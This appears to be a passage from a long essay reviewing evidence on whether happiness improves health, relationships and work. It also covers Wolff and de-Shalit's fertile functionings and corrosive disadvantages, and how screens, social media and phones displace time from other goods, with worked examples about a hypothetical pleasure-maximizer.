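Some of the best evidence on health comes from deliberately exposing people to a cold virus. In *Emotional Style and Susceptibility to the Common Cold*, Cohen, Doyle and colleagues (2003) asked 334 healthy volunteers on seven evenings how happy, lively, relaxed, sad, tense or angry they had felt that day. The researchers then put drops containing a cold virus into the volunteers' noses, quarantined them for five days, weighed their used tissues, and timed how long a dye took to travel from the front of the nose to the back. An infection counted as a cold only if it showed up in these measurements, so volunteers could not be classed as healthy merely because they complained less.

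The third of volunteers with the least positive emotion had 2.9 times the odds of developing a cold as the third with the most. Odds ratios can make differences in risk look larger than they are. Among volunteers with little antibody to the virus, the adjusted rates of illness were 37 per cent in the least positive third and 24 per cent in the most positive. Cheerful volunteers were infected as often as the others but became ill less often once infected. Negative emotion did not predict colds. Cheerful volunteers also slept better, exercised more and had lower levels of stress hormones, but none of this accounted for the difference.

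Cohen, Alper and colleagues (2006), in *Positive Emotional Style Predicts Resistance to Illness After Experimental Exposure to Rhinovirus*, repeated the experiment with 193 volunteers, giving some of them an influenza virus instead. The odds ratio was again 2.9, with a wide confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.1. It barely changed when they controlled for extraversion, and the link was independent of optimism, self-esteem, sense of purpose and self-rated health.

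The researchers had screened out anyone who was unwell, so existing illness is unlikely to explain these results. But they assigned only the viruses and did not manipulate mood, so some inherited trait might make people both cheerful and resistant to colds. Words such as "lively" and "full of pep" also partly describe physical health. That overlap can't fully explain the results, because feeling happy and cheerful predicted fewer colds too. Feeling calm had no statistically clear effect in either experiment.

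### Where earlier illness explains the link

Evidence that happiness lengthens life is much weaker. A well-known study of 180 nuns found that those who expressed the most positive emotion in essays written in their twenties lived about ten years longer than those who expressed the least. Larger studies usually ask middle-aged or older people how happy they are, and by then many are unhappy because they are ill.

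In *Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?*, Liu, Floud and colleagues (2016) analysed 719,671 women from the Million Women Study, which recruited British women through breast screening. The women's median age was 59, and the analysis excluded anyone who already had heart disease, stroke, chronic lung disease or cancer. 39 per cent said they were happy most of the time, and 17 per cent said they were happy only sometimes, rarely or never. About 31,500 died over the next ten years. The table compares death rates in the unhappy group with those in the group who were happy most of the time.

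| Adjusted for age and | Relative death rate of unhappy women |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.29 |
| Treatment for common disorders, including depression | 1.21 |
| Lifestyle and social circumstances | 1.14 |
| Self-rated health | 1.02 |
| All of these | 0.98 |

Adjusting for self-rated health alone removes nearly all of the excess. After all adjustments, the confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 1.01, so any harmful effect is likely to be very small.

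An adjustment like this can also remove a real effect. If cheerfulness had kept a woman healthy for the thirty years before the survey, adjusting for her good health at 59 would hide that benefit. So the study is strong evidence that happiness in late middle age doesn't directly lower the death rate over the following decade, but weaker evidence about the effects of lifelong happiness. Mood may also affect how women rate their health. Liu and colleagues suspect it did among women who reported fair or poor health, because the unhappy women in that group were slightly less likely to die. They give more weight to the 550,737 women who called their health good or excellent, among whom unhappiness was not associated with deaths from heart disease or cancer either.

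*Happy people live longer because they are healthy people* reported a similar result in a smaller cohort, with 1,337 deaths. Each step up a five-point happiness scale went with a 15 per cent lower death rate before full adjustment and a 4 per cent higher rate after it, though the latter was not statistically different from zero. Adjusting for physical health and functioning alone still left a 10 per cent reduction, so they explained less of the association than the title suggests. Adjusting for psychological health left a 6 per cent reduction, but that adjustment is questionable because psychological health overlaps with happiness itself.

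Severe unhappiness can be dangerous. *Unhappiness and mortality*, a paper on a Thai cohort, cites Finnish research that linked unhappiness to about 2.8 times the rate of death from accidental injury over 15 years and seven times the rate of death from intentional injury over 20 years. These deaths are much rarer than deaths from cancer, so finding no link between unhappiness and deaths from all causes combined doesn't rule out a link with deaths from injury. But these findings concern the harm of misery, and a maximizer of pleasure who is already content has little misery left to remove.

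### A randomized trial

Kushlev, Heintzelman and colleagues (2020), in *Does Happiness Improve Health?*, ran something close to the study the 2005 reviewers had wanted. They randomly assigned 155 adults to a twelve-week happiness course or a waiting list. The weekly lessons covered values and strengths, then mindfulness and handling emotions, then gratitude and relationships. The course deliberately left out sleep and exercise, which could have improved health directly.

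People who took the course reported fewer sick days than those on the waiting list. In a subsample of 100, those whose well-being had improved more later reported larger falls in sick days. In their summary, *Can Happiness Make Us Healthier?* (Society of Clinical Psychology), the researchers report that they also measured body-mass index and blood pressure. Average body-mass index in the treated group fell from 26.8 to 25.2, but the effect was not statistically significant. They think future trials should measure signs of sickness such as mucus production or body temperature.

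In both cold experiments, cheerful volunteers reported fewer symptoms than their used tissues and nasal measurements would predict. A course that made people more cheerful could therefore reduce the sick days they report without making them any less ill. People on a waiting list also know that they have not had the treatment, which could affect what they report. And since the course taught people to improve their relationships, better relationships may have caused some of the benefit that the trial attributes to better mood.

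### Evidence from genes

Mendelian randomization is another way to deal with the problem of earlier illness, because illness can't change the genes a person was born with. If some gene variants make people slightly happier, and happiness protects the heart, then people with those variants should have slightly less heart disease. The method fails if the variants affect the heart in some way other than through happiness.

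Lawn, Millard and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the causal effects between subjective wellbeing and cardiometabolic health*, used genetic studies of roughly 83,000 to 339,000 people to test whether well-being affects 11 measures of cardiometabolic health, including heart attacks, cholesterol, blood pressure and body fat. They found no clear effect on any of them. However, each extra point of body-mass index lowered well-being by 0.045 standard deviations.

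Their test of happiness was weak, though. Only three variants met the usual standard for an association with well-being, and only one of those predicted happiness in a separate sample, so they used 84 variants that met a looser standard. They could easily have missed a real but modest effect.

Later studies are more favourable but disagree with one another. In *Association of Autism Spectrum Disorder, Neuroticism, and Subjective Well-Being With Cardiovascular Diseases*, genetically higher well-being was associated with 27 per cent lower odds of heart failure but had no significant effect on coronary disease, heart attacks or atrial fibrillation. *Evidence of a Causal Link Between the Well-Being Spectrum and the Risk* of heart attack does report an effect on heart attacks. *Mendelian randomization evidence for the causal effect of mental well-being* (2024) reports a benefit for healthy ageing.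 That last study's "well-being spectrum" includes neuroticism and depressive symptoms as well as life satisfaction and positive emotion, so some of the benefit may come from being less depressed rather than from feeling more pleasure.

Overall, positive emotion probably makes people feel less ill and may help them resist colds. Whether it prevents serious disease is still unclear.

### Relationships

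The best longitudinal evidence on relationships concerns marriage. In the studies that Lyubomirsky and colleagues collected, happier people were more likely to be married years later. The correlation was 0.20 in a sample of 1,761 people followed for at least four years, and 0.09 in another of 1,322. Among 71 women, those with warmer smiles in photographs coded by researchers were more satisfied with their marriages 31 years later (also a correlation of 0.20).

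When the same person reports both happiness and satisfaction with a marriage, a generally positive outlook could produce the correlation between them. A study of 317 couples avoids this problem by asking both partners. Husbands' happiness correlated at 0.40 with their wives' ratings of the marriage a year later, while wives' happiness correlated at 0.15 with their husbands' ratings. But these figures do not control for how good the marriage was to begin with, and a good marriage would make the husband happy at the start and the wife satisfied a year later.

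Experiments show more directly that mood affects how people treat each other. After researchers put men in either a good or a bad mood, those in a good mood talked more to a woman they had just met and told her more about themselves. Among 94 people, those who watched an amusing film felt closer to someone in their lives than those who watched a neutral one (a correlation of 0.27). People in a good mood also cooperated more in negotiations and helped others more. The reviewers consider the effect on helping one of the most robust findings in the field, though some of the early experiments had only ten or twenty participants.

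None of these experiments followed anyone long enough to see whether a friendship formed or lasted. The closest evidence is a study of volunteering that surveyed 2,681 people twice, three years apart. Happier people increased the hours they volunteered, but the correlation was only about 0.04 after controls. Volunteering also made people slightly happier. The case that positive emotion produces close friendship therefore depends on extrapolating from an hour of friendliness to years of it. That is reasonable, since people make friends partly by being good company, but the size of the effect is unknown.

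### Work and achievement

The weighted average for work is low, at 0.05, but the results vary widely. In two studies of 44 and 63 employees, happiness had correlations of 0.47 and 0.46 with supervisors' ratings one to three and a half years later. In a study of 7,882 former students, cheerfulness at college had a correlation of 0.03 with income 19 years later, and students from richer families gained more from it. In a Russian survey of 4,455 people, the correlation with income over five years was 0.04. Unlike the ratings studies, the two income studies adjusted for other influences. The ratings correlations may also be higher because small studies with weak results stayed unpublished, or because supervisors like cheerful employees.

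Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi measured output directly in *Happiness and Productivity* (2015). They paid people for each set of two-digit numbers they added correctly against the clock. People who had first watched a comedy clip or received snacks and drinks were about 12 per cent more productive. In a further experiment, people who had recently suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family were both less happy and less productive. Because the treatments were assigned at random, the clip or the snacks plausibly caused the 12 per cent gain, but it was measured only over a few minutes of simple arithmetic.

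In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Clement Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward (2024) looked for the same effect in an ordinary job. They surveyed telesales workers at a large telecommunications company every week and linked the answers to sales records. Good sales also make workers happy, so the researchers needed something that affected sales only through mood. They used the weather workers could see from their desks, which depended on both the sky and the building's design. Happier workers sold more, mostly because they turned more of their calls into sales. They did not come to work more often or take fewer breaks. The estimate is valid only if a gloomy view affects sales through mood alone and not, for example, through alertness.

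A good mood ought to help with persuading a customer, but it does not help with every task. In experiments in the 2005 review, people who had been given candy solved more anagrams, while people who had seen funny cartoons did worse on problems in formal logic (a correlation of −0.43 among 57 people). Lyubomirsky and colleagues' explanation is that people take a good mood as a sign that all is well, so they rely on shortcuts that have worked before. These shortcuts save effort on familiar problems but fail on new ones, particularly if nobody points out the mistakes. People in a good mood do think carefully when they know that much depends on the answer. The reviewers still suspect that mildly gloomy people may be better at jobs such as monitoring a nuclear power plant.

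Some genetic evidence suggests that well-being improves general cognitive ability. *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture* estimates the effect at 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.46. Weaker signs of an effect on memory and on executive functioning, the ability to plan and control one's thoughts, were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

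### From a better mood to maximal pleasure

The experiments support complementarity over a limited range. A dime, a comedy clip or a sunny window moves someone from an ordinary mood to a slightly better one. Even the people the 2005 review calls happy are those who often feel mild pleasure. None of this evidence comes from people whose pleasure was near its maximum, and extrapolating from a few small improvements in mood is a poor way to predict what happens there.

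Lyubomirsky and colleagues give one reason to expect that the benefits of positive emotion will not keep rising steadily as it increases. Happy people still feel bad when things go wrong. In one laboratory study, chronically happy people became sad, anxious and discouraged after hearing that they had done badly. The reviewers think such reactions help people to notice threats, give up shortcuts that have stopped working and protect what they have. Someone whose pleasure never dropped would lose these warnings. She might not notice, or might not mind, that a friend had stopped calling. The reviewers do not settle what normally stops happiness and success from increasing each other until happiness reaches "dysfunctional levels".

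The experiments also raise mood with things like candy, which take almost no time away from friends. They therefore measure how pleasure affects sociability when the two don't compete for time. Someone maximizing pleasure soon runs out of such quick sources and has to spend hours getting more. Suppose each extra unit of pleasure makes a woman better company and so adds 0.3 units of friendship, while each hour she takes from her friends removes 0.5 units. If the next unit of pleasure takes h hours away from her friends, her friendship changes by 0.3 − 0.5h.

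| Hours taken from friends for one more unit of pleasure | Change in friendship |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 |
| 0.25 | +0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.70 |

She will probably choose the pleasures that take the least time first, so h rises as she goes on. Friendship therefore grows with pleasure at first, but starts to fall once another unit of pleasure takes more than 36 minutes from her friends, even though being cheerful still improves her company as much as it did at the start.

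## Fertile functionings and corrosive disadvantages

Philosophers who study poverty call a functioning fertile if it helps to secure other functionings, and a disadvantage corrosive if it causes further disadvantages. For example, a woman who gives up her friends for pleasure may have relied on them more than she realised. If they helped to keep her healthy, find her work and lift her mood, then without them she will eventually lose some of the pleasure she was after.

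A functioning is something a person manages to be or do, such as being well nourished, being healthy or having friends. The term comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who also counts being happy as a functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* gives his example of riding a bicycle, in which riding is the functioning and the bicycle is only a resource. People differ in what they can do with the same resource. Binder and Coad explain in *Disentangling the Circularity in Sen's Capability Approach* that a loaf of bread does less for someone with a parasitic disease than for someone who is well fed. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it.

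### Wolff and de-Shalit's interviews

The two terms come from *Disadvantage* (Wolff and de-Shalit, 2007), a book about whom governments should help first. People can be badly off in many ways, and there is no common measure for ranking a sick person against a lonely one. Wolff and de-Shalit argue that the ranking matters less if disadvantages cluster, because people who are sick, lonely and poor at once are clearly among the worst off.

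In interviews, nearly 100 providers and users of welfare services in Israel and England chose the three most important of fourteen categories on a card. Ten categories came from a list by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and four were new. Six stood out: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, control over one's environment, affiliation, and "sense, imagination, and thought", which includes education. Affiliation means living with others, caring about them and having their respect.

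Interviewees thought affiliation was among the most fertile functionings, because people who feel they belong somewhere cope better with threats to their other functionings. One man had grown up in a London slum where neighbours helped one another. After the government demolished it and offered the residents new housing, the community fell apart, and his family became homeless and unemployed.

Wolff and de-Shalit acknowledge that the interviews have no statistical weight, so they also draw on other research. In an Israeli study of people who were seventy in 1990, 61 per cent of those who felt lonely had died by 2002, compared with 29 per cent of those who did not. These are raw death rates, and an illness could both make someone lonely by keeping her at home and shorten her life. Another study interviewed about 180 people in a town and a kibbutz under missile fire from Gaza. Affiliation was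 the only variable that predicted who coped and who became depressed, though depression can also make people feel cut off from their neighbours.

### Corrosive when missing, fertile when present

Lacking a good can be corrosive even if having it is not fertile. Wolff and de-Shalit point out that living in constant fear of assault damages most of a person's life, while complete safety may bring no further advantage. By contrast, a sense of humour may help those who have it without much harming those who lack it. Restoring a good also may not undo the damage caused by losing it. If parental abuse led someone into drug addiction, the addiction may continue after the abuse ends.

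Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, adopts both terms but calls corrosive disadvantage the "flip side" of fertile capability. Her main example is Vasanti, an Indian woman who had left a violent husband. A loan from SEWA, a women's organisation, allowed her to stay away from him, earn a living, take part in politics and make friends. The violence had damaged her health, her emotions, her relationships and her ability to plan. Nussbaum thinks different goods are fertile in different contexts.

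She also complains that Wolff and de-Shalit do not make clear whether the benefits of affiliation come from having friends or from being able to make them. The difference matters a great deal to someone who maximizes pleasure, because if the ability is enough, she can let her friendships lapse and keep the benefits as long as she could still make new friends.

### How the loss of a job spreads

Comparing people with and without jobs is a poor way to find out whether unemployment damages health, because ill people are more likely to lose their jobs. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) studied workers in Pennsylvania who lost jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, linking their employment records to deaths up to 2006. Among men who had long worked for the same employer, the death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after displacement, and still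 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that a man who lost his job at forty would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life if such increases lasted indefinitely.

Much of the damage may come through lost income. Sullivan and von Wachter suggested in an earlier working paper, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes* (2007), that lower and less stable earnings could explain an important part of the effect. According to a summary by Aldenhoff (2014), lasting loss of income could explain 50 to 75 per cent of it.

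China's mass layoffs from state-owned enterprises provide a further test because a policy change caused them. Song and Lim (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality*, followed 3,494 workers and found that losing a job raised the death rate by about 50 per cent. Losing a job in one's thirties multiplied the rate by about two and a half.

Job loss does not damage everything, however. Eckhard (2020) used a long-running German survey in *Gender Differences in the Social Consequences of Unemployment* and found that unemployment led to social isolation only among men, and only when it lasted a long time. An American study, *Job displacement and subjective well-being*, found that laid-off men rated their lives lower than other men did, but found no significant difference for men whose plants had closed. Employers choose whom to lay off, whereas a closure takes everyone's job, so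 some of the laid-off men may have been worse off to begin with. Another explanation, offered in the study, is that laid-off men lose more earnings and stay out of work longer.

### Clusters with a common cause

Disadvantages could also cluster without causing one another, if something else, such as low income, caused them all. *Childhood Adversity and Trajectories of Disadvantage Through Adulthood*, a study of people born in Stockholm, makes no assumption about the direction of causation, since poor health can be both a cause and a result of hardship.

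Disadvantages also cluster more loosely than the interviews suggest. *Coexisting Disadvantages in later Life* reports that, in a sample of 765 older people, physical health problems correlated at 0.34 with difficulty in everyday tasks, 0.28 with psychological problems and 0.22 with limited finances. The correlation with limited social resources was only 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Undeserving, Disadvantaged, Disregarded*, a study of people receiving food aid in Finland, found much tighter clustering, with 41.5 per cent having severe economic, social and health problems together. But people seek food aid because they are already in trouble, so this figure can't show how tightly disadvantages cluster in the population.

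The figures for older people allow a rough check on whether money is the common cause. If two problems are linked only through a third, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with the third. Physical problems correlate at 0.28 with psychological problems and at 0.22 with limited finances. If finances were the only link, psychological problems would have to correlate with limited finances at 0.28/0.22, or about 1.27, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. The estimates are imprecise, though. If the true correlation between physical problems and limited finances were 0.38, the top of its confidence interval, the required correlation would be 0.74, which is very high but possible.

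Raising people's incomes would be a more direct test. Wolff and de-Shalit cite Susan Mayer's study of why poor children in the United States do worse at school. Mayer estimated that doubling the incomes of the poorest fifth of families, from an average of $10,000 to $20,000, would lower the high-school dropout rate only from 17.3 to 16.1 per cent. She concluded that once a family can meet its children's basic needs, the parents' characteristics matter more than additional money. Wolff and de-Shalit reply that poverty may still have caused the harm, even if more money would not repair it.

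### A test on British households

Binder and Coad tested which functionings lead to improvements in others. They used data from 1991 to 2006 from a survey that interviewed the same British adults every year, and examined whether a change in one functioning predicted changes in the others over the next two years. Using changes removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a cheerful temperament or a wealthy family. Their main model used about 60,000 observations.

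Being happy was a resource for many other functionings. Some functionings, including good housing and satisfying social relations, were largely independent. This fits poorly with the interviewees' view of affiliation but doesn't refute it. Someone who has close friends throughout the survey shows no change in friendship, so the method can't detect how those friends help her.

Binder and Coad measured happiness with twelve questions that also cover depression and distress, so their result for happiness might mean only that misery is corrosive. They also caution that one change may predict another without causing it.

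Changes in different functionings were only weakly related within the same year. Changes in happiness correlated at 0.14 with changes in health, but below 0.02 with changes in income, food spending and car access. Errors in survey answers weaken correlations between changes more than correlations between levels, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. Even so, goods that are correlated across people may change almost independently from year to year within one person's life.

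### When a corrosive loss slows the maximizer

Friendship can survive as a means to pleasure, as health did in the sixteen-hour day, but beyond some level it may stop adding to pleasure. Suppose a woman has 40 free hours a week and maximizes the pleasure she gets from concerts, food and films. Time with friends gives her no pleasure in itself, but loneliness reduces her pleasure from everything else. If she spends no time with friends, she gets 0.4 units of pleasure from each hour of her other activities. Each weekly hour with friends raises that figure by 0.1, up to six hours. At that point she is no longer lonely, and more time with friends doesn't raise it further.

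| Hours with friends | Pleasure per remaining hour | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 25.9 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 34.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

She spends exactly six hours with friends. If she used to spend 20, maximizing pleasure takes away 14 of them. The corrosive effect of loneliness begins only below six hours, so it keeps her from becoming isolated but doesn't prevent this large loss of friendship.

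Even this protection disappears if she finds a pleasure that doesn't depend on her ordinary functioning, as it did with the drug in the sixteen-hour day. If loneliness can't spoil the new pleasure and it yields 0.9 units an hour, she gets 36 units by spending all 40 hours on it, so she abandons her friends even though it is less intense than her present pleasures. She would do the same for any such pleasure that yielded more than 0.85 units an hour.

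A loss can also be severe by medical standards and still do little to deter a maximizer. Suppose a forty-year-old man would otherwise live to eighty, and leaving work shortens his life by 1.5 years, as in the upper estimate from Pennsylvania. He still gains lifetime pleasure if his remaining years are at least 4 per cent more pleasant. The total loss may be greater, because unemployment can make life less pleasant as well as shorter. *COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion*, a study of more than 15,000 American service workers during the pandemic, found that job loss reduced happiness and worsened sleep. But those workers had not chosen to leave, and a man who quits with enough savings might fare better.

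People must also foresee the loss. During the 1995 heat wave in Chicago, which killed 739 people, many elderly residents kept their windows shut because they were afraid of crime. Wolff and de-Shalit, discussing Eric Klinenberg's study of the disaster, call this an inverse cross-category risk, in which a person endangers one functioning to protect another. News reports had not given these isolated residents the advice they needed. Slow damage is also easy to miss, and if lost health or trust is hard to restore, someone who notices the damage only when her pleasure starts to fall may be unable to undo it.

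### Whether more of a good keeps helping

The evidence suggests that money helps with other goods mainly up to a threshold. Mayer found that extra income did little for children once their basic needs were met, and Wolff and de-Shalit cite work by Michael Marmot, who studies inequalities in health, suggesting that income matters much for health only when it is low. A pleasure-maximizer might therefore keep enough money to avoid poverty and need no more for the sake of health.

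In Israel in 2002, unemployment was 14.3 per cent among people with at most four years of schooling, 11.5 per cent among those with nine to twelve, 6.9 per cent among those with thirteen to fifteen and 4.5 per cent among those with sixteen or more. The largest drop comes after twelve years, well above basic literacy. These figures do not show that schooling caused the difference. Wolff and de-Shalit point out that education helps people partly by putting them ahead of other applicants, an advantage that would disappear if everyone had a degree. But an individual can still gain this advantage by studying longer.

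Nobody seems to have located the threshold for friendship. Wolff and de-Shalit cite age-adjusted death rates that are twice as high among poorly integrated white Americans as among well-integrated ones, and four times as high in Sweden. These figures compare the two ends of the range, so they don't show whether a fifth close friend adds anything to the benefits of the first four. Binder and Coad's equations can't show this either, because Binder and Coad assume that each extra unit of a functioning has the same effect whatever the starting level. If the fifth friend does nothing for a woman's health or mood, maximizing pleasure gives her a reason to keep seeing him only if she enjoys his company more than anything else she could do with the time.

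## What television, social media and phones displace from the day

According to the displacement hypothesis, screens harm people's other goods by taking up the time those goods need, as when someone spends an evening watching television or looking at a phone instead of seeing a friend. *Adolescents' screen time displaces multiple sleep pathways and elevates depressive symptoms* (Hökby, Alvarsson and colleagues, 2025) traces the term back to at least 1988, when people argued about television much as they now argue about phones. Screen time is easy to measure, and researchers have been able to change it or study changes that people did not choose. These studies are some of the most direct evidence on whether goods compete for time in ordinary lives.

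### A time budget for two hours of phone use

An extra hour on a screen must replace an hour of something else, unless the two overlap, as when someone watches television while cooking. The effect on welfare is the difference between how much the person benefits from the screen hour and how much she would have benefited from what it replaced. Even a pleasant hour on the phone can therefore leave her worse off if she would have spent it on something better.

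Suppose a woman gets three units of pleasure from each hour on her phone and starts using it for two more hours a day.

| Time taken from | Minutes | Pleasure per hour it used to give | Change in pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| Waiting and idling | 30 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Friends | 30 | 6 | −1.5 |
| Total | 120 | | −0.5 |

She gets six units of pleasure from the phone but gives up six and a half. All of the harm comes from the half-hour she takes from her friends. If she had taken both hours from television, neither her pleasure nor her friendships would have changed. To tell how screens affect someone's life, we therefore need to know which activities they replace as well as how many hours she spends on them.

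### Other reasons why heavy users might sleep less or see fewer people

Lost time is only one possible reason why people who use screens a lot might sleep badly or have fewer friends. The content may upset them. An exciting game may keep them awake after they switch it off, an effect that sleep researchers call arousal. Or people may turn to screens because they can't sleep or have nobody to see. Here "displacement" means only the loss of time, though Hökby and colleagues also use it for stressful content, arousal and the effect of light from the screen.

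If screens affect people only by taking up time, an hour of messages should displace as much sleep as an hour of films. If content matters, swapping one app for another could make someone happier without freeing any time. To rule out reverse causation, researchers need an outside change in screen use, caused for example by a payment, a software block or a mountain that blocks a television signal.

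### Television

*Television's Impact on Everyday Life* (1972), by the sociologist John Robinson, was one of the first large comparisons of people with and without a television. It used time diaries that people in twelve countries kept in the mid-1960s, when many households still had no set. People with a television spent less time on radio, cinema and books, which meet some of the same needs. They also slept less and spent less time at social gatherings away from home. But the households that bought sets early may already have differed from the rest, perhaps by preferring to stay in.

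In *The Impact of Television* (1986), Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues studied three Canadian towns. One, which they called Notel, had no television reception until 1973. Of the other two, one already had a single channel and the other had four. Two years after television reached Notel, its residents took part in fewer community activities than before. The town had lacked reception because of its location, not because its residents were unusually sociable, so reverse causation is unlikely. But only one town gained television, and something else could have changed there in the same years.

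The political scientist Robert Putnam suggested in *Bowling Alone* that television had played a major part in the decline of American social groups. Olken (2009) points out in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* that Putnam's only evidence of causation was Williams's study. Olken looked for better evidence in more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains block the signal to some villages but not to their neighbours. The number of groups in a village can't affect its reception, but it can affect how much television people watch. An incompetent village head, for example, might organize few activities and so leave people with little to do but watch television, which would then wrongly appear to be the cause of the inactivity.

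The table shows what went with each additional channel that a village could receive, after adjustment for geography and other village characteristics.

| Outcome | Difference per additional channel |
|---|---|
| Television and radio use | 14 more minutes a day |
| Number of social groups in the village | 7% lower |
| Group meetings attended per adult | 11% lower |
| Number of groups that run a savings club | 14% lower |
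| People who say that others can generally be trusted | 4 percentage points lower |

The 14 minutes are split equally between television and radio, because villages with good reception of one usually have good reception of the other. The figures for groups and meetings come from hamlet heads. When Olken asked villagers themselves, attendance at meetings was only about 4 per cent lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. Attendance at religious groups did not fall. Most of the decline was in other groups, such as neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer work on village facilities.

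Olken asked about social visits in the past week to check whether people were watching television with friends instead of going to meetings. Visits had not increased, and if anything they had fallen, most clearly those to and from households with no television.

An extra fourteen minutes of television and radio a day adds up to about 21 hours over three months. In that time the average adult attended about 11 meetings, so an 11 per cent fall is a little over one meeting. If a meeting lasts two hours, missed meetings account for only about a ninth of the extra television and radio time. The rest must have come from other parts of the day or overlapped with chores, which people can easily do while listening to the radio. When a good receives only an hour or two a week, losing even a small part of that extra time can noticeably reduce it.

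Lost time may not explain the whole decline. Olken takes the fall in trust as a sign that television and radio changed people's attitudes as well as their schedules, and people who trust their neighbours less may go to fewer meetings even when they have time.

Olken also compared places across Indonesia before and after private channels began broadcasting in 1993. Each new channel lowered the chance that someone took part in any social organization over three months by 2.4 percentage points. This supports the result from Java, because fixed differences between places can't explain a change over time. In the Java villages, attendance at meetings about a road-building project fell by about 3 per cent per channel, but just as many people spoke at the meetings, and no more of the project's money went missing.

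### Giving up one app

Researchers can study social media experimentally by paying people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had randomly chosen users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. Their subjective well-being rose. They also knew less about the news, so Facebook had been adding to one good, knowledge, while taking time from another, relationships.

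In that experiment, people reported their own use of time. Before the 2020 presidential election, some of the same researchers ran a much larger experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and tracked what participants did on their phones. They paid about a quarter of the participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to do so for one week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the time people saved on Facebook, and all the time they saved on Instagram, went to other apps on the same phone.

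The strongest evidence against the idea that social media mainly displace offline life is that people who left Instagram gained no offline time. Their emotional state, a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, still improved by 0.041 standard deviations, compared with 0.060 for people who left Facebook. The effects of displacement therefore need to be separated from those of content. Allcott and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from replacing Facebook or Instagram with apps that offer a different experience. Both effects are small next to the 0.27 standard deviations of the average psychological treatment, and the Instagram effect is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

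A third experiment found that more of the saved time went to offline activities. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, paid randomly chosen users to cut back on Facebook or Instagram and monitored their phones. Offline activities took up 39 per cent of the time saved on Facebook and 29 per cent of the time saved on Instagram. The phone monitoring couldn't detect television viewing, so some of this time may have gone to another screen.

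In both phone-tracking studies, most of the time freed from Facebook went to other phone use. Their results for Instagram differ. One possible reason is that the earlier study took place during the pandemic, when there was less to do outside the home. Another is that people who cut down can choose which minutes to give up, while people who deactivate lose all of them.

Goodman and colleagues explain where the time went with a theory that the economist Gary Becker published in 1965. In Becker's theory, people combine goods with time to produce what they enjoy, so an activity takes both money and time. Someone who gives up a cheap but time-consuming activity tends to fill the hours with other time-consuming activities, even ones that serve a different purpose. She is also likely to turn to whatever already occupies much of her day. This fits the finding that only 6 per cent of the time saved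 on Facebook went to Instagram and Snapchat, the apps most like it. Games received more of that time than any other kind of app, and the largest share of the time saved on Instagram went to YouTube.

Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, when the US government sued it for monopolizing social networking. Meta argued that it competes with everything else people do with their time, so evidence that users readily switch to games or offline activities helped its case. This is a reason to treat the 39 and 29 per cent figures with caution, but not to dismiss a randomized experiment.

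### Giving up the internet on the phone

If people who cut back on one app spend most of the saved time on others, blocking the others too should shift more of that time offline. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested this with 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada. Software blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks, but they could still call, text, and go online with a laptop or tablet. Half started the block immediately, while the rest waited two weeks and served as a comparison group in the meantime.

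Average phone use in the group that started the block at once fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended. In the waiting group, it barely changed at first, from 336 minutes to 322, then fell to 190 once that group's own block began.

Participants rated how much time they had spent on various activities in the past week, from 1 (a lot less than usual) to 5 (a lot more). The combined average rating for socializing in person, exercise, being in nature, hobbies and reading books rose from 2.75 to 3.36. The average for news, television and online video on any device fell from 3.10 to 2.70, so people did not just move their viewing to a laptop. Time spent on calls and messages did not change. People also felt more connected to others.

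These ratings can't be converted into minutes, so nobody knows how much of the two and a half hours went to friends and how much to books or walks. The comparison is also weaker than the rest of the trial, because Castelo and colleagues pooled the two groups and compared each person's answers before and after the block, without using the waiting group as a control. Participants knew the study was about phones and well-being, so they may have reported what they thought the researchers expected.

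Well-being rose from 4.65 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale in the group that started immediately, and did not change significantly in the waiting group. Castelo and colleagues then estimated how much of the before-and-after gain each measured change accounted for.

| Change | Share of the gain in well-being |
|---|---|
| More self-control | 40% |
| Feeling more connected to others | 20% |
| More time offline | 17% |
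| Less time on news and video | 11% |
| More sleep | 5% |
| Unexplained | 8% |

The three time-related changes account for about a third of the gain. Stronger friendships may also depend on time, so the true share could be higher. But this method can't show that any of these changes caused the gain, since people who feel better may also exercise more and see more of their friends.

The contrast with the deactivation experiments may reflect what else people could do. Someone who loses Instagram still has YouTube, games and the rest of the internet on her phone. Without mobile internet, the nearest alternative is often something off the phone. So one app may mainly displace other apps, while mobile internet as a whole may displace walks, hobbies and time with other people. Differences between the samples could also explain part of the contrast, as 83 per cent of Castelo's participants were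 keen to use their phones less.

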